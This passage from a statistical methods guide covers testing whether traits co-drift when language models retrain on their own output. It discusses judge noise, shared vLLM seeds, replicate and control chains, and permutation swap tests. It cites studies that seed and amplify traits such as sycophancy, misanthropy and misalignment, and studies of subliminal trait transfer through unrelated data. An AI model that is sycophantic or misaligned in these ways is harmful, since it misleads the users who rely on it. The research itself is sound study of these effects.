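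A baseline from the starting model also may not suit later generations. With 500 answers, the standard deviation of a measured share is 0.6 points if 2 per cent of answers contain hedging, but 1.8 points if 20 per cent do. The experimenter should therefore repeat the scoring on a few late models as well. Repeated scoring will still miss a judge's bias toward one chain's style, because that bias is the same each time the judge scores the chain.

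### Which noise more sampling reduces

An experimenter who can afford more scoring has to decide what to increase. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, split the variance of a model's average score into parts. With n prompts, m answers to each prompt and K judges scoring every answer, the variance is

V(prompts)/n + V(answers)/(nm) + V(residual)/(nmK) + V(judges)/K.

The fourth term is slightly smaller when the judges come from a limited panel, and it is zero when the whole panel scores everything. More answers per prompt reduce only the second and third terms. More prompts reduce the first three, and only more judges reduce the fourth.

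| Source of variation | What reduces it |
|---|---|
| Sampled answers | More answers per prompt, or more prompts |
| Choice of prompts | More prompts |
| Random variation in one judge's scores | More scores from that judge |
| Choice of judge | More judges |
| Training run | More chains |

These terms vary in size between tasks, but the choice of judge is often the largest. For the three models in *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), generating new answers produced 1.6 to 3.1 times as much variance as rerunning the judges on the old ones. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, the standard deviation between three judges was two to four times that of one judge run ten times. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) attributed 43.8 per cent of the variance in a safety benchmark to differences between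 judges and less than 0.5 per cent to prompt wording.

Wording may matter more if the format changes too. In one test in *AgentJudgeBench* (2026), replacing a structured rubric with a one-sentence instruction lowered a judge's agreement with the correct labels by 4.8 to 6.5 points, while changing the temperature moved it by at most 0.6 points. The effect did not appear consistently when a second judge and model were tested. Messing kept the rubric and the answer format fixed, which may explain why the results differ.

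A judge that is equally strict with all replicate chains does no harm, because subtracting the average removes the strictness. The harm comes from a judge's bias toward some chains over others. Anand measured the equivalent bias for his systems and showed that it limits reliability. With one judge and unlimited questions, reliability on MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, could not exceed 0.60 across his nine judges, or 0.80 across the six current ones. If two traits each had a reliability ceiling of 0.60 and their judges' errors were independent, a true correlation of 0.7 would appear as at most 0.42, however many prompts the experimenter added. If one judge scored both traits, its biases might instead raise the measured correlation.

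Comparing answers in pairs raised Anand's ceiling to 0.986. An experimenter could likewise ask which of two chains gave the more formal answer, presenting each pair in both orders, instead of scoring each answer from 0 to 5.

Variation between training runs is different because it includes the drift the experimenter wants to study. More scoring gives a better estimate of this variation but does not reduce it.

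### Subtracting a noisy starting score

Experimenters usually report how far a trait has moved from generation 0. All replicate chains start from the same model, so subtracting a single measured starting score from every chain shifts them all by that score's error. Suppose that 20 per cent of the starting model's answers hedge, but the experimenter scores 500 answers and finds that 18.2 per cent do, a typical error. Ten unchanged chains will then appear to have risen by about 1.8 points on average. Judged by the spread between chains, the standard error of that average is below 0.6 points, so the rise looks highly significant, and adding more chains makes it look even more significant.

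If the same 500 answers also contained too little formal text, formality will appear to rise as well. This error shows up as a jump in both traits at generation 1 in all chains, after which they stay level. It looks like a shared trend but doesn't change the correlation between the traits across chains, because adding the same constant to every chain does not affect a correlation. The correlation can change if the experimenter scores the starting model afresh for each chain, because each chain then has its own starting error, which may be common to both traits. It is best to score the starting model once, on at least as many answers as all the chains together. Comparing the chains with control chains at the same generation avoids the need for a starting score.

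The same problem affects single runs. Roe and colleagues applied their 15-point threshold to every generation from the fourth onwards, measuring the rise from the first model they had trained to show the trait. If that first score is 5 points too low, the measured rise is 5 points too large in every later generation. Taking the highest of several generations adds to the bias because it favours scores with upward errors.

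Changes between successive generations share an error too. If the score for generation 4 is too high, the change from 3 to 4 looks too large and the change from 4 to 5 too small. For a random walk whose steps have variance D, measured with error variance E, the correlation between successive changes is

−E / (D + 2E).

With no drift, the correlation between one measured change and the next is −0.5. In the earlier example, where the error had twice the variance of one generation's drift, it is −0.4. An experimenter might conclude that the trait falls back after every rise. In a restarted chain it may really do so, because of the pull back towards the starting model. The baseline from an unchanged model shows how much of the negative correlation is due to error.

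This pattern can also reveal errors that the two traits share. Suppose the errors in formality and hedging have covariance c within a generation and are independent between generations. They add 2c to the covariance between the two traits' changes in the same generation, but −c to that between formality's change in one generation and hedging's change in the next. Coupled random walks measured with independent errors have no such negative covariance. Ten generations of one chain are too few to show the negative covariance clearly, but an experimenter can pool the changes from all chains after subtracting the shared trend. If formality and hedging rise together in one generation and a rise in either tends to be followed by a fall in the other in the next, the experimenter should check the scoring before concluding that the traits are coupled.

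## Running chains that are independent of one another

Good scoring shows how far each trait has moved in one chain. Testing whether two traits tend to move together requires many chains, each free to turn out differently. A replicate chain therefore repeats the whole process, from the first training texts to the last model, with new random draws.

Scoring more answers from one chain cannot replace running more independent chains. In the earlier example, hedging starts at 20 per cent and drifts by about 4 points (one standard deviation) in ten generations. Suppose one chain ends at 24 per cent, measured on 5,000 answers. The standard error of that measurement is 0.6 points, so the final model almost certainly hedges more than the starting model did. But about a third of chains without any trend would end at least that far from where they began. The 5,000 answers precisely measure a single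 outcome. If the formal answers among them also tend to hedge, that is a reason to expect chains that gain formality to gain hedging too, but it doesn't show that they do. Biologists use the term pseudoreplication for counting repeated measurements of one case as separate cases.

Experiments with language models rarely have many true replicates. Guo and colleagues ran each condition with five random seeds and plotted every run beside the average. They note that with five runs, a 95 per cent bootstrap interval contains the true value only about 81 to 83 per cent of the time.

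### What to redraw

Chance enters a chain when the model samples words to write the training text, when training shuffles the examples, and when some methods add new weights with random starting values. If an experimenter redraws only the order of the data, every chain trains on the same first batch of text and has the same sampling error. A batch with too much formal, hedged text would raise both traits in all the chains, which would look like a shared trend. Over ten generations of pure drift, a tenth of each chain's variance would be common to all of them.

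Choosing the prompts that elicit the training text is harder. If all chains share the same prompts, the effect of a scholarly batch becomes part of the trend they share, but the result holds only for those prompts. The result extends to the whole pool if each chain draws its own, but then the prompts can make formality and hedging covary. Large draws keep this effect small. If a fifth of the pool is scholarly, the share in a random draw of 4,200 prompts has a standard deviation of about 0.6 points, against 6 points in a draw of 40. An experimenter limited to small draws could run some chains on shared prompts and others on fresh ones. If the two traits covary more in the second group, the extra covariance comes from the prompts.

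Whether to retrain the starting model depends on the claim. A developer who wants to know what will happen to one existing model can start every chain from it. Testing a claim about models trained in a certain way requires several starting models trained that way, because they may differ from the start, as the eight owl-preferring models of Vo and colleagues did.

### How much the starting model matters

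The reruns by Roe and colleagues show how large this difference can be. To test whether a trait grows when a model trains on its own output, they first had to give a model the trait. They chose seven traits: a mystical tone they call "bliss", misalignment (in practice, risky financial advice), hopelessness, superstitious optimism ("lucky"), sycophancy, pessimism about Nvidia's shares, and misanthropy. For each model and trait, they searched for the smallest number of examples that would lift the trait score past each of 5, 20, 40, 60 and 80 out of 100. They started the chains from the resulting models.

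The chains used three training methods. In supervised fine-tuning, each generation learned to reproduce its predecessor's answers to people asking for advice. In synthetic document fine-tuning, it learned from documents that its predecessor had written from a neutral opening, such as a headline about a science competition. With both methods, each generation's training normally restarted from the initial model as it was before seeding. The third method was direct preference optimisation, the preference training described earlier.

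In the document setting, 12 of 270 trials (4.4 per cent) met the 15-point criterion for amplification: five for bliss, five for pessimism about Nvidia and two for misalignment. These trials covered three traits and four models with varying amounts of data, so they were not replicates. Some of the twelve may be noise, since trials with upward errors are more likely to meet the criterion.

Supervised fine-tuning produced some more striking rises. The lucky score climbed in two chains whose seeded model had trained on 24 examples, but with 26 examples it fell almost to zero by the sixth generation. Roe and colleagues took this as a sign that amplification is very sensitive to the amount of data. The ten reruns mentioned earlier suggest that chance is a simpler explanation. They started from the same seeded model and none repeated the rise, so its absence with 26 examples is no evidence that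 the two extra examples made a difference.

The absence of a rise in ten replicas does not prove that its probability is zero. A rise with a 26 per cent chance of occurring in each replica would be absent from all ten about one time in twenty. The original run does not count as an eleventh replica, because Roe and colleagues chose to repeat it after seeing it rise.

Sycophancy, by contrast, rose again in half of its reruns. Hopelessness rose in eight of ten replicas under the usual restarts, and in six of ten when each generation continued from the previous one's weights. If every run had a 10 per cent chance of a rise, five or more rises in ten runs would occur less than twice in a thousand sets of ten. Chance alone therefore does not explain these figures well, and something in the seeded model or the settings made a rise likely.

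Roe and colleagues then retrained the seeded model as well, using a new random seed, and no replica in any of these cases reproduced the rise. Across all their replication runs, 43 of 170 replicas amplified when they reused the seeded model, compared with 1 of 170 when they retrained it. Hopelessness accounts for 36 of the 43, leaving only 7 among the 110 replicas for the other traits.

The contrast partly reflects how the seeded models were trained. For hopelessness, going from 14 examples to 16 raised the model's level from 5 to 40, and two more examples took it past 80. Because the level rose so steeply, changing the random seed often left the retrained model without the trait, so there was nothing to amplify. The 1 in 170 figure therefore reflects failures to seed the trait as well as failures to amplify it. To separate them, one could retrain the seeded model until it reaches the original's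 trait level and only then start the chain.

For coupling, the starting model adds a second layer of variation. The covariance between two traits across chains becomes

C(total) = C(starting models) + C(chains from the same model),

and chains that all descend from one seeded model reveal only the second part. If an experimenter runs four chains from each of five seeded models, the twenty chains are not twenty independent cases. Suppose differences between the seeded models account for 80 per cent of the variance in a trait. By the same formula as for judges with correlated errors, four chains from one model are worth 4/(1 + 3 × 0.8), or about 1.2 independent chains, when estimating the trait's average. All twenty are worth about six.

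### When every chain rises

Continual preference training gave much steadier results, with every round pushing the model further from the initial model's answers. The bliss score rose strongly, misanthropy moderately and misalignment hardly at all. Traits also grew when the rejected answers came from the model two generations back. Roe and colleagues reran the supervised chains with ten new seeds but did not do the same for these, though the growth appeared over a wide range of batch sizes and other settings.

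Passing on the weights was not enough to make traits grow, since no trait grew when the weights were passed on in the document setting, which has no preference pairs. Restarting the preference-trained chains mostly stopped the growth, so it seems to need both repeated preference training and weights that retain its effect.

Ten replicate chains run this way might all become more formal and hedge more. The evidence for coupling is still in how they deviate from that shared trend, and the experimenter has to look for it before the traits saturate and the chains become alike.

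### One seed for a whole batch

Redrawing the sampling noise takes more care than just setting a new random seed. Liu and Han (2026) showed in *Break Step* that one common way of setting a seed links all the answers in a batch, and can then link one generation to the next.

The problem arises in vLLM, a widely used program for running language models. To choose the next token (a word or piece of a word), vLLM draws a random number q for every token in the vocabulary from an exponential distribution with mean 1. It divides each token's probability p by its q and outputs the token with the largest ratio, so each token is chosen with probability p. But a request that carries a seed gets its own random number generator, started from that seed. When vLLM applies one set of sampling options to a whole batch and those options include a seed, every request gets the same draws for its first token,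 the same draws for its second, and so on.

A word with a very small q then wins in many unrelated answers at once. If its draw is x, it wins in a share

w = exp(−x(1 − p)/p)

of the requests that give it probability p, averaged over the draws of its competitors. With p = 0.2 and x = 0.1, w is 67 per cent. Averaged over all possible values of x, w equals p, so a test of single requests would find nothing wrong. The effect is plain in a batch. At one position, StableLM-2-1.6B wrote "in" in 262 of 800 continuations, against about 5 expected from its rate elsewhere.

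Fine-tuning on this text makes the winning words more probable. If the next generation uses the same seed, the same words receive the same small draws and win by more. Liu and Han describe this with a simple model in which training closes a fraction η of the gap between a word's probability and its share of the text:

p(next) = p + η(w − p)

With η = 0.5 and the draw fixed at 0.1, a word's probability rises from 20 per cent to 44, 66 and then 80 per cent over three generations. With a new draw each generation, the expected change is zero. At 20 per cent, the word's probability rises only if its draw is below 0.40, which happens one time in three.

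Liu and Han compared four seed rules to separate the two effects. They trained restarted chains on 2,100 continuations per generation and calculated the number of distinct four-word sequences as a fraction of all four-word sequences. This fraction started at 0.98 when the batch shared a seed and at 0.999 when each request had its own. The table gives the fraction after three generations.

| Seed rule | Same seed for the whole batch | Same seeds in every generation | StableLM-2-1.6B | StableLM-3B |
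|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed | Yes | Yes | 0.152 | 0.051 |
| Fresh | Yes | No | 0.955 | 0.981 |
| Fixed per request | No | Yes | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| Independent | No | No | 0.999 | 1.000 |

The collapse required both sharing and replay. In the replayed StableLM-2-1.6B chain, the phrase "Directory Wedding Simple Instructions" appeared in 2 of 800 continuations at the start, then in 16, then in 577, and finally in all 800. Seven models from five families ended between 0.045 and 0.38 under the replayed rule, and at 0.98 or higher with independent seeds. Most of these results come from one chain each, but the contrast appeared again in three models with a second chain seed, which also changed the prompts. All the models had between 1 and 4 billion parameters. At a sampling temperature of 0.7 instead of 1.0, the replayed seed had no visible effect on the two models tested over six generations.

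Using a new shared seed for each generation removes the consistent push but leaves far too much drift. In Liu and Han's model, a shared draw gives a rare word at a given position about a thousand times the variance it would have with 2,100 independent samples, as if the next generation had trained on two examples. In one of their chains, a phrase that was absent until generation 4 appeared in 14.5 per cent of continuations by generation 8. Correcting the seed afterwards does not undo the damage. When they sampled the last replayed StableLM-2-1.6B model with a separate seed for each request, its dominant phrase still appeared in 46 per cent of continuations.

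### Keeping chains apart

Chains that share a seed are not independent. When Liu and Han reran replayed chains with the same seed, the final fraction of distinct sequences changed by at most 0.017, and even this difference came from small numerical variations in the software, so ten such chains are nearly ten copies of one chain. The dependence also extends to different models. With the same seed, "La County Public" appeared in 35 per cent of one model's continuations and, a generation later, in 71 per cent of another's. It did not appear in either model's chain with independent seeds.

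If the shared draws favour both "however" and "perhaps", formality and hedging will rise in every chain that uses the seed. When all the chains use it, the rise looks like an effect of the training procedure, although it comes from one seed. When only some do, both traits rise in those chains relative to the others, so the traits look coupled. In the worst case, ten chains are five pairs of duplicates. A correlation beyond ±0.63 is significant at the 5 per cent level for ten independent chains, but two unlinked traits will produce one about a quarter of the time when there are only five.

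The remedy is to give each request its own seed, calculated from the chain, the generation and the request. Liu and Han multiply the chain number by 1,000,000 and the generation by 100,000, then add both to the request number, so request 17 in generation 3 of chain 42 gets the seed 42,300,017. This works for fewer than 100,000 requests per generation and for generations 0 to 9. In generation 10, chain 42 would reuse chain 43's seeds from generation 0, so longer chains need wider ranges. Simpler formulas can overlap much sooner. For example, if the seed is just the chain number plus the generation number, chain 1 in generation 2 gets the same seed as chain 2 in generation 1.

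Leaving out the seed also keeps the answers in a batch independent, but vLLM then draws from a general seed. An experimenter who restarts the program with the same general seed for each chain would repeat the same draws in every chain. Hugging Face's Transformers library also keeps the answers in a batch independent, but resetting it to one seed at the start of every chain would create the same problem.

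Each scoring request also needs its own seed. If all requests share one, the same random draw can put a hedge into hundreds of answers, and averaging over more answers will not remove the error. Scoring both traits with that seed may also give them a shared error, even if their prompts are different.

Checking how often continuations open with the same three words can reveal a shared seed before any training. In five of the models that Liu and Han tested, 6 to 9 per cent of continuations had the same first three words as another in the batch when the batch shared a seed, compared with at most 0.3 per cent when the seeds were separate. The check only works if the prompts are all different, because repeated prompts produce similar openings even with separate seeds.

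Chains can also differ because of hardware rather than drift. One chain, replayed on two computing clusters, gave results up to 0.07 apart, four times the largest difference between reruns. If formal chains ran on one cluster and less formal ones on the other, the cluster would be a confounder. The experimenter should use one cluster throughout, or assign chains to clusters at random and compare them only within each cluster.

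### Control chains

Replicates show how much chains differ under one procedure, but not which part of the procedure changes a trait. To find that out, the experimenter needs control chains, which go through the same training without the part meant to change the target trait.

Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models*, show why such a control is necessary. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait through data that seem unrelated to it, such as the preference for owls that passed through number sequences. They prompted a teacher model to love a particular animal, had it continue number sequences or solve school mathematics problems, and removed any text that mentioned the animal. They then trained a copy of the original model on the remaining text, and trained a control model on data from a teacher without the animal prompt.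 Throughout training, they measured the probability that the model would begin its answer to questions such as "What is your favorite animal?" with the animal's name.

On average, the control training changed these probabilities by 0.03 percentage points with number sequences and −0.17 with mathematics, while training on the biased data raised them by 3.0 and 3.3 points. In the control runs, the probabilities of individual animals moved more than these averages suggest. Some rose, others fell, and some jumped before returning towards their starting level.

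Preferences that were more common at the start fluctuated more during control training. Yanagisawa and colleagues measured each animal's fluctuation as the standard deviation of its probability over the training steps. The standard deviation correlated with the animal's initial probability at 0.83 in the mathematics setting (40 cases) and 0.87 with number sequences (60 cases). The fitted slopes were 0.074 and 0.014, so an animal that started 20 points more probable than another would fluctuate by about 1.5 points more in the mathematics setting and 0.3 points more with number sequences.

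These fluctuations are within single rounds of fine-tuning, averaged over three random seeds, so they do not measure drift across generations. But they fit the earlier formula for drift, in which the noise grows with a trait's frequency up to 50 per cent. A control trait should therefore start at about the same level as the trait under study. If hedging starts at 20 per cent and the control trait at 1 per cent, ordinary movement in hedging will look exceptional by comparison.

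A control chain needs the same filter and the same number of examples, training steps and generations as the trait chains. If the filter removes more text from the trait chains than from the controls, the two groups train on different amounts of data, which can change how far they drift. The experiment also needs several control chains, since a single one can drift by chance. If formality and hedging both rise in most control chains, the training procedure causes at least part of the rise.

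An experimenter may pair each trait chain with a control that receives the same prompts. This makes the comparison more precise, because any difficult or unusual prompts go to both chains. But the pair then counts as one case, not two.

### Chains without training

Training is the expensive part of a chain, and some experiments avoid it. In a transmission chain, a model rewrites a text, another copy with the same weights rewrites the result, and so on, as in the game of telephone.

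In *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*, Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) ran five chains of 50 generations from each of 20 human texts. They did this for several models and three instructions (rephrase the text, take inspiration from it, or continue it), measuring toxicity, positivity, reading difficulty and length at every step. For one model and one instruction, all 100 chains require only 5,000 generated texts. Guo and colleagues generated ten times as many for a single generation of one trained chain.

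Of the 100 chains, only the five that share a starting text are replicates of each other. A correlation between difficulty and length across all 100 could come from the starting texts, since a scientific abstract and a children's story may already differ in both. To look for co-drift, one would subtract the average of those five chains from each chain's difficulty and length, then correlate what remains.

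Perez and colleagues looked for attractors, levels towards which a property moves wherever it begins. They fitted a straight line predicting a text's final level from its initial one. A flat line means that the chains end at the same level wherever they start. Toxicity had stronger attractors than length, and open-ended instructions produced stronger attractors than narrow ones. A strong attractor complicates the study of co-drift because it adds a shared trend whose direction depends on the starting text, and once the chains have converged, it leaves few differences between them to correlate.

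The chains also need random sampling. In *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models*, Geng, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) had models rephrase single sentences 50 times in a row. With greedy decoding, the chains soon repeated themselves. One model alternated between "We begin with a prologue" and "We start with a prologue". With sampling, the chains produced many more distinct sentences. Rerunning a greedy chain from the same sentence would give almost the same path, so it yields no replicates. Resetting the random number generator to the same seed at every step creates a similar problem, because each text then determines the next.

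Transmission chains are a cheap way to test seeds, scoring and analysis before paying for training. They cannot show that two traits of a model are coupled under training, because the same fixed model writes every text in the chain. If texts that become more formal also become more hedged, this reflects how that model rewrites text. Training might strengthen the association, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

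### Checklist

- Count complete chains as replicates, not answers, generations or repeated scores.
- Sample new training text in every chain from generation 0 onwards, and redraw the data order and any random initial weights.
- Decide whether the chains will share training prompts, and limit the claim to those prompts if they do.
- If the claim covers a way of training models, retrain the starting model several times and check its trait levels before each chain begins.
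- Give every request its own seed, and search the full list of seeds for duplicates across chains, generations and scoring runs.
- Before training, send different prompts to the starting model and check how many answers open with the same three words.
- Run all chains on one system, or assign them to systems at random.
- Run several control chains with the same amount of data and training, and compare traits that start at similar levels.
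- Leave out the run that first suggested the link, and report every chain that follows, including those in which nothing happened.

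## Testing co-drift by swapping traits between chains

Pairing a trait from one independent chain with a trait from another shows how closely traits drift together by chance. Formality may rise in chain 1 while hedging rises in chain 4, but neither change can have caused the other, because the two chains never shared any text. If formality and hedging drift together no more closely within chains than between them, their co-drift is not evidence of a link.

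Neuroscientists make the same comparison with pairs of neurons. Two neurons that respond to a flash of light will fire together in every trial, whether or not they are connected. Researchers therefore pair one neuron's recording from one trial with the other neuron's recording from a different trial, and check how much synchrony remains. *Conditional Modeling and the Jitter Method of Spike Re-sampling* (2011) treats this trial shuffling as a permutation test. For chains, the steps are:

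1. Choose a statistic that measures how closely the two traits agree, such as the correlation across chains between the change in formality and the change in hedging.
2. Compute it for the true pairing, in which each chain's formality goes with its own hedging.
3. Keep the formality records in place, reassign the hedging records among the chains, and compute the statistic again. Do this for every possible reassignment.
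4. Count the pairings that do at least as well as the true one, including the true one itself, and divide by the total number of pairings. The result is the p-value.

With n chains there are n! pairings (n × (n − 1) × … × 1). Their statistics together form the *permutation baseline*.

### An invented example with six chains

Suppose six replicate chains change by these amounts over ten generations, in percentage points. The numbers are invented.

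| Chain | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in formality | 4 | −3 | 6 | 1 | −5 | 3 |
| Change in hedging | 3 | −1 | 5 | −2 | −4 | 2 |

The squared deviations from the average sum to 90 for formality and 57.5 for hedging, and the products of the paired deviations sum to 66. The correlation is therefore

r = 66 / √(90 × 57.5) = 0.92.

Swapping the hedging figures doesn't change either trait's average or spread, so we can compare pairings using only the sum of the products of the raw changes. For the true pairing, this sum is 12 + 3 + 30 − 2 + 20 + 6 = 69. One pairing gives the highest possible sum, 73, because it ranks the chains in the same order on both traits. Another gives 72, and three give 69, including the true one. So 5 of the 720 pairings have a sum of at least 69, and p = 5/720 = 0.007.

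This p-value is one-sided, which is appropriate only if the experimenter predicted a positive correlation before seeing the data. Another five pairings give correlations of −0.92 or lower, so the two-sided p-value is 10/720, or 0.014.

An ordinary correlation test on these six pairs gives a two-sided p-value of 0.010. It is valid here because the chains are independent and each contributes only one number per trait, but it assumes that the changes are normally distributed. Swapping does not require that assumption, and it also works for statistics that use every generation, where there is usually no ready formula.

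Traits from ten chains can be paired in 3,628,800 ways, so an experimenter would normally test a random sample of the pairings. If b of m random reassignments show co-drift at least as strong as the true pairing does, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1), where the added ones count the true pairing.

### Why a trend does no harm

The test assumes that the chains are *exchangeable*, meaning that renumbering them would not change the probability of any set of results. Replicate chains are exchangeable if they follow the same procedure with independent random draws. If hedging is also independent of formality, every pairing of hedging records with formality records was equally likely, so the probability that the true pairing ranks among the best k of the n! pairings is at most k/n!.

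This argument holds whether a trait rises steadily, levels off or wanders over time, because each record moves to its new chain whole, with its generations in order. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* uses the term whole-block exchangeability for this kind of swap.

In the earlier model of drift, formality changes by aₜ + eₜ in each generation and hedging by bₜ + fₜ. All chains share the trends aₜ and bₜ, so swapping traits between chains changes only which chain's eₜ is paired with which chain's fₜ. The test therefore compares only the part of the change that differs between chains. If training had added another 20 points of hedging to all six chains in the example, the correlation would still be 0.92 and the p-value would still be 0.007.

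### Why shuffling the generations fails

Shuffling the generations within one chain gave false alarms for random walks, and it fails for trends too. It destroys the trend in one trait but not in the other, so the true series agree better than the shuffled ones even when the traits are unrelated.

Papadopoulos and Psannis (2026), in *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often this happens. They trained agents to play two repeated games, a social dilemma and a coordination game, for 12,000 rounds. The agents chose mostly at random at first and explored less as training went on, so their choices had a trend. Papadopoulos and Psannis then paired agents from separate runs and tested whether one agent's past choices helped to predict the other's next choice. The paired agents had never met, so neither could have influenced the other.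 When significance was judged by shuffling the order of one agent's rounds, the result was significant for all 2,000 pairs from the social dilemma and 99.95 per cent of pairs from the coordination game.

Swapping uses these mismatched pairs as its baseline. If two traits share a trend, the swapped pairs will also agree strongly, so the true pairs have to agree even more strongly. The shuffling test has no such comparison. When Papadopoulos and Psannis added artificial links to their data, the shuffling test flagged every pair, whether the link was strong or absent.

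Sliding one series in time, as in the shift tests described earlier, does not solve this problem. Liang, Dyson and colleagues (2026), in *False positive control in time series coincidence detection*, prove that the method controls false positives when both series are stationary, but a series with a trend is not stationary. When one series was shifted with its end wrapped round to its start, the test still gave false positives in 100 per cent of pairs in one game and 98.2 per cent in the other.

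Free shuffling can still produce too many false positives after the trend is removed. Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, studied tests for whether neighbouring values in a single series are correlated. Shuffling gives the correct false-positive rate if the values are independent, but if they are uncorrelated and still dependent, the rate can come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent, even without a trend.

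More restricted shuffles do better. In *Independence Testing for Temporal Data*, Shen, Chung and colleagues (2019) permute blocks of time points, a method meant for series without a trend. For series with a trend, Papadopoulos and Psannis divided the training period into short blocks and shuffled rounds only within each block, where the trend was nearly flat. False positives fell to 5.25 and 5.50 per cent, but the rate was still 9.80 per cent in a version of the social dilemma with four learning agents. The method also needs long records. Papadopoulos and Psannis divided 12,000 rounds into 16 to 256 blocks, whereas a chain of ten generations has hardly any room for blocks.

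### Choosing the statistic

The total change in each trait is easy to interpret, but it depends only on the first and last generations. To use the whole record, the experimenter can subtract each trait's average across chains at every generation, correlate the traits' deviations within each chain, and average the correlations over the chains. The swap test remains valid after this subtraction because reassigning a trait's records among the chains doesn't change its average.

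A shared trend reduces the test's power, meaning its chance of detecting a real link. If both traits rise steadily and the experimenter doesn't remove the trend, almost every pairing will have a correlation near 1, so the true pairing can hardly stand out.

The choice of statistic depends on the kind of link. If more formal training text increases hedging a generation later, one can pair formality in each generation with hedging in the next. For nonlinear links, one can use distance correlation. It gives high values even for unrelated random walks, but it does so for the swapped pairs too, so the comparison is still fair.

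The experimenter must choose the statistic and the range of generations before looking at the results. In *Permute-match tests*, Yuan and Shou develop a version of the swapping test and analyze fish schooling. In the reviews published with the paper, one reviewer asked whether the result would change if a 20-second window began later in the recording. The same question arises if an experimenter reports generation 8 after finding nothing in generation 10.

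An experimenter can search over generations and still get a valid p-value by running the same search on every swapped pairing. For example, they might compute the true pairing's correlation at each generation from 5 to 10, take the highest, and do the same for each swapped pairing. The baseline then consists of the highest correlation from each pairing, so the search gives the true pairing no advantage.

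### Matching records when there are few chains

A test with few chains cannot produce a small p-value. With n chains there are n! possible pairings, and the test counts the true one, so p is at least 1/n!. With three chains the minimum is 1/6, so no result can be significant at the 5 per cent level, however closely the traits agree.

Yuan and Shou's permute-match test can give lower p-values. It computes the association between every formality record and every hedging record, not just an overall statistic for each pairing. The table below gives invented correlations for three chains.

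| | Hedging in chain 1 | Hedging in chain 2 | Hedging in chain 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality in chain 1 | 0.81 | 0.35 | 0.65 |
| Formality in chain 2 | 0.40 | 0.72 | 0.15 |
| Formality in chain 3 | −0.10 | 0.55 | 0.60 |

Each formality record correlates best with the hedging record from its own chain, which makes this a *perfect match* for formality. The match is not perfect for hedging, because chain 3's hedging record correlates better with formality in chain 1 (0.65) than in chain 3 (0.60).

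A perfect match is less likely to occur by chance than a top rank among the n! pairings. To see why, hold the hedging records fixed and draw a new formality record that is unrelated to them. It has some probability q₁ of correlating best with the first hedging record, q₂ with the second, and so on, and these probabilities add up to 1. If the n formality records are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability that all of them match their own partners is

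q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ.

This product is largest when all the probabilities equal 1/n, so it cannot exceed 1/nⁿ. The same limit applies to a perfect match for hedging. A perfect match has a p-value of 1/nⁿ if the experimenter chose its direction beforehand, and 2/nⁿ if a match in either direction would count. In the three-chain example, these p-values are 0.037 and 0.074, compared with 0.17 for plain swapping.

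| Chains | Pairings | Lowest p from plain swapping (1/n!) | Lowest p if either direction counts (2/nⁿ) | Lowest p if the direction is fixed (1/nⁿ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 0.17 | 0.074 | 0.037 |
| 4 | 24 | 0.042 | 0.0078 | 0.0039 |
| 5 | 120 | 0.0083 | 0.00064 | 0.00032 |
| 6 | 720 | 0.0014 | 0.000043 | 0.000021 |
| 7 | 5,040 | 0.00020 | 0.0000024 | 0.0000012 |

If there is no perfect match, the experimenter can use plain swapping instead, with the average association as the statistic. This second chance to reject does not increase the error rate, because whenever there is a perfect match, the true pairing also ranks first in the plain test.

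The limit of 1/nⁿ is often too cautious. If the three probabilities in a test with three chains are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, a perfect match occurs by chance 1.8 per cent of the time, while the limit is 3.7 per cent. A second reviewer of the test pointed out that an error rate below the nominal level can reduce power.

The lower p-values also require the chains to be independent, because the calculation above multiplies probabilities. Plain swapping needs only exchangeable chains, which is a weaker assumption. An experimenter can accidentally break independence by subtracting the average across chains to remove the shared trend, because the deviations in each generation then sum to zero. With two chains, the deviations of one are the exact opposite of the other's. If the first chain matches its own partner, so does the second, and a perfect match occurs half the time instead of at most a quarter.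 Plain swapping remains valid because the p-value it assigns to a perfect match with two chains is 1/2!, which is also one half. For permute-match, it is safer to estimate the trend from a separate set of chains, or to correlate each chain's changes from one generation to the next without subtracting an average.

Permute-match also needs whole trajectories, because one number for each trait is not enough to calculate a correlation within a chain. Replacing the correlation with the product of the two changes would not help. In the six-chain example, every positive change in formality would match best with the largest rise in hedging, 5, and every negative change with the largest fall, −4. The six formality records would share two partners, so a perfect match would be impossible. Trajectories give each record its own shape, though short or smooth records may still be too similar to tell apart.

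### Correcting for many pairs

A two-sided p-value of 0.014 is fairly strong evidence if the experimenter chose formality and hedging in advance. It is weak evidence if the experimenter picked them because they had the lowest p-value of the 190 pairs among 20 traits, since we would expect two or three unlinked pairs to have a p-value that low by chance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so the threshold for 190 pairs is 0.05/190, or 0.00026. With plain swapping, six chains can't reach this threshold because their lowest possible p-value is 0.0014, and seven chains reach it only if the true pairing beats all 5,039 others. Permute-match reaches the threshold with six chains and just misses it with five.

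Narrowing the question reduces the number of chains required. Suppose the experimenter wants to know only whether formality is linked to any of the other 19 traits. Plain swapping with a Bonferroni correction would still need at least six chains, but the *maximum-statistic correction* needs fewer. The experimenter keeps each chain's 19 other traits together, reassigns the formality records among the chains, and notes the strongest of the 19 correlations, ignoring its sign. Repeating this for every reassignment shows how strong the top correlation tends to be by chance. A correlation in the original, unswapped data is significant if it is stronger than the top correlation in at least 95 per cent of pairings.

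All 19 comparisons now form one test, so four chains are enough in principle. The correction also allows for overlap between traits. If ten of the 19 traits are different measures of a scholarly style, they rise and fall together in every reassignment. They therefore create fewer separate chances of a false positive than ten unrelated traits would, so the cut-off is lower. A Bonferroni correction would still count them as ten separate tests.

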